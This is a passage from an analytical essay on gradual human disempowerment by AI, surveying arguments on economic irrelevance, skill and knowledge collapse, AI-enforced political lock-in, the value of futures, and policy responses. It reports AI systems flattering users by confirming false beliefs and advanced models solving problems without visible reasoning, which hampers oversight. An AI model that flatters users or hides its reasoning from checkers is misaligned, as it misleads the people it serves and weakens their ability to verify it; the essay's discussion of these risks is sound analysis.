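He is probably right that humanity has never steered its own history, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not assume that it has. A farmer in 1900 had no control over the world economy, but other people still wanted his wheat. Kulveit and colleagues worry that, with AI, nobody will want anything from people like him.

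Their argument doesn't require a conspiracy either. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by more than four-fifths between 1920 and 1960 as individual farmers bought tractors. In the same way, thousands of competing companies could each decide that they no longer needed people. Competition would protect people from a single powerful AI, but it would also put pressure on any company that kept employing people for their own sake.

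Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and sue. Cowen's argument is strongest if people keep these rights, because then companies have to compete for their money and politicians for their votes. He would have to show that competition between AIs would protect the rights of people who have nothing to sell. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that these rights lose their force when nobody needs the people who hold them. One test would be to track whether governments that still hold free elections pay less attention to voters as more of their revenue comes from AI.

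### Could loyal AIs look after people?

People may not need to follow everything themselves if AI does what its users want. A woman who can't understand a 3,000-page law could ask her own AI to read it, explain how it affects her and object on her behalf, much as people now hire lawyers. Such AIs could also help millions of people act together. They could detect that a company had changed its terms, organise a boycott within minutes, and work out a demand that most customers supported. Groups of ordinary people have often failed to defend their interests because organising took too much time.

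Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates of this kind. But they doubt that making each AI loyal would be enough, because every AI could serve its own user faithfully while the overall result was bad for people, as in the earlier example, where the companies' AIs raised profits and the ministry's AI gave its honest forecast. A loyal delegate would also be in a weak position if its client had nothing to bargain with, like a union negotiator whose members can't strike. It would help most while people still had votes and property to defend.

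AI delegates could change this outcome by reaching agreements that bind everyone. Each company gains by replacing its workers, even if its owners would prefer a society where people still mattered. The companies' AIs could in principle negotiate the same limits for all of them. The deal would have to cover companies abroad, or those that signed would lose business to those that hadn't. Anyone relying on this solution would have to show that such agreements can hold, that people without much money can afford a capable delegate, and that the delegate is loyal to them.

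The delegate's loyalty may be the hardest thing to show. People who approve of an AI that confirms their false beliefs might well prefer a flattering delegate to an honest one. They can't simply leave the checking to specialists either, because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. OpenAI's researchers have found that this ability grows as the models improve. A second AI could check the first, but then people would have to know whether to trust the second.

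People could still judge some delegates by their results, as Ruth can judge the water. She knows she wants it to be clean, and a laboratory can test whether it is. She would find it much harder to judge an AI that represented her in politics. If she had asked an AI for her political opinions since childhood, it could represent those opinions perfectly, and she would have no others to compare them with.

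## Whether flourishing would last, and proposals to keep it stable

Whether people in an abundant world would go on living well depends on what they could do after something went wrong.

Societies now have several ways to recover from a disturbance. When a hospital's computers fail, the nurses go back to paper because they remember how. Voters can remove a bad government, customers can leave a bad company, and people who are bored usually look for something to do. Most of these remedies require skills, bargaining power or alternatives, and people could gradually lose all three while living very well.

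### A tipping point in skill

A toy model with arbitrary numbers shows how a temporary disturbance can do permanent damage. Let S be the skill of Ruth's town at running its own water supply. Each year the town loses 10 per cent of its skill, and it gains 0.1 if the staff practise. With regular practice, S settles at 1, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss. But the staff practise only while S is at least 0.6, because below that they are so much worse than the AI that practice seems pointless.

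Now a budget freeze stops all practice. If it lasts four years, S falls to 0.66. The staff then start practising again, but S takes 12 years to get back above 0.9. If the freeze lasts five years, S falls to 0.59, nobody starts practising again, and the skill decays permanently.

The town could still recover by making practice compulsory. After the five-year freeze, one year of this would raise S to 0.63, and the staff would then keep practising without being required to. If the town waited until S had fallen to 0.1, about 22 years after practice stopped, it would need eight years of compulsory practice.

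A better AI makes the town more fragile. If the staff compare themselves with a better machine and give up when their skill is below 0.7, a four-year freeze is already too long. If they give up whenever their skill is below 1.1, they stop practising even at full skill, and the decline starts without any disturbance.

All this assumes that people practise only while they are fairly good compared with the AI, but chess players keep practising even though AI is much better than they are. If the staff practised because they enjoyed it, S would return to 1 from any level. But few people run water pumps for fun, so a society might lose its engineering skills even if its people stayed good at chess.

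### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, derive a tipping point from people's incentives. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to know what a bond is and how much risk she can bear. When she studies, she learns about both, and some of what she learns adds to the shared knowledge. If an AI agent tells her exactly what to buy, she is better off and doesn't have to study, but she no longer adds to what others can use.

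If people respond to better advice by learning much less, society can settle into one of two states, with plenty of general knowledge or with none. As the AI becomes more accurate, a smaller disturbance can push society into the state with none, and beyond a certain accuracy that is the only possible state. In that state, personal advice is useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. Acemoglu and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, which has become less active as people ask AI instead. The decline is evidence that people share less knowledge, though not that they have less.

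In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model contains only identical people who learn for their own benefit. Real societies also have older experts who teach because they care about their students or their reputation, and better AI advice would not remove those motives. Even a few such experts would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

That is correct, but knowledge could still settle at a very low level. If devoted teachers added 0.02 a year to the town's skill, S, after everyone else stopped practising, S would settle at 0.2, far below the 0.6 at which others would join in. Also, today's older experts learned when their skills were in demand, and it is unclear who would replace them.

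A more serious problem with the model is that AI now produces general knowledge itself, as it has in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for this. In the extension, some knowledge always survives, but people's own learning can still collapse. The realistic danger is probably that the knowledge will exist but hardly any people will have it.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human skill as growing when people do tasks themselves and fading when they delegate them to AI. In the model, people delegate more as AI improves and as others delegate more, and human skill then collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert ability. By their measure, GPT-4 passed that point in March 2023.

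Their evidence doesn't support such a precise threshold. They estimated how fast people forget in four fields, using a single result for each. One of these results was the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors, which the Norwegian trial did not reproduce. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for how much pupils delegate, but many other things in schools changed over those two decades.

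Similar models produce different results. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's ability to adapt also collapses once they rely too heavily on AI. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), human abilities may decline, improve or oscillate, depending on how AI changes the way reasoning and knowledge support each other.

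Park and colleagues suggest that people keep practising without AI. In their simulations, people who had to do 20 per cent of tasks without it kept nearly twice as much skill. Occasional AI failures also helped because they forced people to practise. In the toy model, by contrast, practising a fifth as much would leave S at only 0.2. The town would have to test its staff to find out how much practice is enough.

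### How one failure leads to another

The four predicted failures could also make each other worse. If only the government's AI can run the power grid, officials can't threaten to stop work when a president refuses to leave office. A new ruler would have a strong reason to keep people dependent, for example by closing the engineering schools. People without a purpose may join a movement that offers them one. If two such movements each fear that the other will use the machines against it, each has a reason to seize the machines first.

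An example with invented numbers illustrates how much these links could matter. The baseline case assumes that somebody tries to seize power in 2 per cent of years and that society defeats nine in ten attempts. Dependence reduces the share defeated to one in two, and lost purpose doubles the number of attempts. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds within a century.

| | Attempts in 2% of years | Attempts in 4% of years |
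|---|---|---|
| Society defeats 90% of attempts | 18% | 33% |
| Society defeats 50% of attempts | 63% | 87% |

The link from lost purpose to political violence is the most doubtful. The students who protested in 1968 were comfortable, while the unemployed men of Marienthal became apathetic, leaving their political party and walking slowly. If people became apathetic, fewer would try to seize power, but fewer would also be willing to resist an attempt.

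One problem can sometimes relieve another. A long power cut would give people practice and something useful to do, and a shared danger can bring neighbours together. But a society can benefit from a crisis only if it survives, and it might never recover from a successful seizure of power.

### Locked in and content

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, because rulers died and their successors had different aims, subjects rebelled, neighbours invaded, or a new technology disrupted the existing order. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes.

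A dominant power could train an AI to understand and enforce its constitution, and build police and military robots that obey that AI. It could store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident would destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, it could reload the original to check whether their aims had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

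A regime that could design the next generation's preferences could make people approve of it, so it would not need to spy on them. People could also edit their own minds. A believer, for example, might do so to ensure that no evidence could ever shake his faith.

*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticises an earlier version of the argument, which assumed that most of the world's great powers would agree to set up such an institution. The post argues that this is utopian because it would require something close to world peace. This is a strong objection to a worldwide lock-in, but MacAskill now points out that a single country could do the same at home and later come to dominate the others. He is not confident that any of this will happen.

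People could permanently lose power to AI and still all be healthy, rich and satisfied. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count this as a possible catastrophe even so. They do not think that delegating a great deal to AI is enough to cause it. People can still reverse course if they keep the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

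### Why a pleasant future might still fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even a very comfortable future could miss most of the good that humanity could achieve. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live as they like, with no war, hardly any animal suffering and a restored natural world.

Their main reason is that one serious flaw can spoil an otherwise good society, and its members may not notice the flaw. Many past societies accepted slavery, and a future one might own billions of conscious digital workers and think of them as software. It might also misunderstand what makes life go well. For example, it might fill the world with blissful machines and lose nearly everything of value, if friendship and achievement matter too. Or it might choose a world of striving and friendship when only pleasant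 experience matters, and so waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating a future's value as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of only 0.1. If five factors vary independently and every score is equally likely, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while the top 0.1% of futures have values of at least 0.48.

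The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. With that assumption, the model puts the chance of reaching even half the value of that 1-in-1,000 future at about 1.5 per cent. If all five factors rose and fell together, perhaps because a wise society gets most things right, the chance would be about 13 per cent, so a great future would still be unlikely.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill's model doesn't allow its factors to be negative, so it leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering digital minds. Including them would make it more important to avoid terrible futures than to perfect good ones.

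Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value is also hard to accept. They count a future as worth less than half of the best possible one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Most people would surely refuse to give up the common-sense utopia for that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive, but they find that most ways of making moral views precise support it. On a view that simply adds up wellbeing, for instance, a wonderful civilisation that fills the Milky Way achieves only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because there are so many other galaxies.

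A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with only a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible one need not be bad to live in. Our own world without any harm or pain might be such a future. Someone who cares mainly about the people who will live in it could reasonably be satisfied with that. But even they have a reason not to make it permanent, because the inhabitants could be content without realizing whom they were wronging.

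### Aiming for a place to stop and think

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which people could find their way to a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to see where they are. It would have abundance, little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. The footnoted version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), adds that viatopia's expected value must be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future.

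MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which people have always done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended. One commenter, Simon, asks where MacAskill's approach and Popper's would lead to different decisions. Asteroid mining might be one case. A government trying to end a metal shortage would start mining as soon as it could, but *How to make the future better* warns that whoever first seizes the solar system's resources could outgrow everyone else without fighting, and it suggests delaying the rush for those resources so that options stay open.

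David Mathers, another commenter, doubts that people who can't describe utopia could describe viatopia any better, and notes that MacAskill's list omits concentrated wealth and power. The omission is serious because a dictator could provide abundance, safety and stability, then decide alone what future to pursue. Wei Dai asks who would judge which arguments were better. People disagree about that too, and he thinks most people lack the ability or philosophical training to reflect on their values well. The users who rated conversations higher when Claude had confirmed a false belief are some evidence for his worry.

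Simon thinks that competitive markets, with the right taxes, might be the best route. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that a market can be perfectly efficient while one person has nearly everything and billions stay poor, so a good outcome may depend mostly on redistribution. Tristan Katz would prioritize delaying the transition because its speed makes it so dangerous.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more broadly to MacAskill's method, following Popper in arguing that no theory can work out in advance what people have to work out for themselves. This objection is stronger against ranking whole futures by value than against viatopia, which leaves the choice of future to the people who will live in it. They could entrench rules that keep change possible, such as regular elections and a right to leave, without fixing what anyone chooses.

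### Taxes and payments

Most practical proposals deal with only one or two of the failures. Trammell and Patel's global capital tax would limit how far ownership could concentrate, but it needs nearly every country to take part.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 a customer spent on using a model. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token count. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without data centres would get a share. The tax would miss people who run models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that it might slow innovation and that the leading AI countries could block it.

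The proposed token tax would exempt businesses that use AI to make other products. A bakery that replaced its staff with AI would not pay it, but someone who talked to a chatbot for company would. The exemption avoids taxing the same product several times, but it does little to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers.

Irwin and colleagues also want governments to pass the tax before they lose interest in citizens who no longer produce revenue. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would itself make governments depend on AI for revenue instead of on people's work. It would replace the lost revenue but not the influence people had as taxpayers. Voters would need to secure that influence separately, for example with a legal right to a fixed share of the proceeds.

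Universal payments would prevent poverty and let people refuse bad treatment from an employer or a spouse. Amodei thinks they would be a small part of the answer. Payments leave people to find their own purpose, and the German trial suggests some would do this well. A government could threaten to stop paying its critics, so the payments would have to be automatic and hard for any minister to withhold.

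### Jobs for people

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum". They take the post-growth view that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher output. They would use the gains from AI to fund guaranteed jobs doing work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support, teaching and restoring damaged land.

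Guaranteed jobs could give people company, recognition and practice, and the results from the refugee camp and Marienthal are encouraging. But the refugees believed the counting they did was useful. If a robot could restore a wetland in an afternoon, a worker restoring the same wetland would need another reason to think the job mattered. A government that employed most of the population would also have great power over it. And if everyone were expected to take a guaranteed job, people who preferred to paint or look after grandchildren might feel the shame that many unemployed Germans stopped feeling when they retired.

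O'Neill and colleagues would also leave enjoyable work to people and give AI the dull and dangerous work. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to automation, by 2013 estimates, tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. By 2023 estimates, that pattern had weakened or reversed, because language models can do parts of the work of teachers, therapists and executives.

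Reserving such jobs for people would protect both purpose and skill, but it might harm others. If an AI helped patients more than a human therapist could, banning it would make them suffer to keep the therapist's work meaningful. Reserving jobs is easier to justify where people want a human anyway, as in live music, or where they can choose, as when parents pick a school with human teachers. It is hardest to justify in medical research, because people would die as a result of the delay.

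### Who owns AI, and how much it may do

O'Neill and colleagues suggest limiting private power over AI through cooperatives, non-profit laboratories, or an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A workers' cooperative suits AI badly because a highly automated company might have only a few hundred workers to share its profits. O'Neill and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that all of humanity has a stake. Public ownership would spread the gains more widely, but it would also give the state control of the most capable AI. It would therefore need several independent bodies, each able to stop the others from misusing the AI.

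The same economists prefer "tool AI", which helps people solve particular problems, to agents that act on their behalf. They cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Using such systems instead of agents would address dependence most directly, because people would still make the decisions. But companies already use agents widely, so governments would have to take away a useful technology, and a country that did so alone might fall behind its rivals.

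Acemoglu and colleagues propose making AI agents' advice less accurate, which in their model leaves people better off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center summarises the proposal as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while people rebuild their knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. In a hospital, this would mean giving some patients worse advice than the AI could offer, which few doctors would accept.

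A gentler method, used in teaching, is to have the AI give hints instead of answers. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who used GPT-4 freely did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it, while students whose AI gave hints did no worse. A hospital could similarly ask doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That would keep them in practice without hiding anything from the patient, but it would take time, and hospitals under pressure would be tempted to drop it.

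### Measuring flourishing instead of output

Governments that judge themselves by output may not notice any of these problems. O'Neill and colleagues would replace the goal of economic growth with the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a model in which everyone has enough and nobody exceeds the planet's limits. They argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people have met their basic needs. Stevenson's data don't support that, since she found no income above which life satisfaction stops rising. Output is still an incomplete measure, though, because it can grow while people lose their friends or their freedom.

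In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose measuring physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would then judge an AI system by its "return on flourishing", meaning how much it improved wellbeing compared with what would have happened without it, relative to its costs and risks. Gains in one area could not cancel out serious harm in another. Nobody has yet tested the method in a field trial.

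Companies could improve their scores without improving people's lives. For example, a company that had to reduce loneliness could give everyone an affectionate chatbot. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent three weeks using chatbots that varied in how flattering they were. Those who used the more flattering ones became less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot.

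*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) adds that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. This would look like success in a satisfaction survey, and a country that had designed its citizens to be content would score even higher.

Governments could guard against this by also measuring what people are able to do. They could test whether doctors can diagnose without AI, count how often voters manage to overrule a ministry, and record how many people leave a community each year and what they lose by leaving. Ruth's town could run its pumps without the machine for one week a year. The water might be slightly worse, but the town would find out whether it could still manage on its own.
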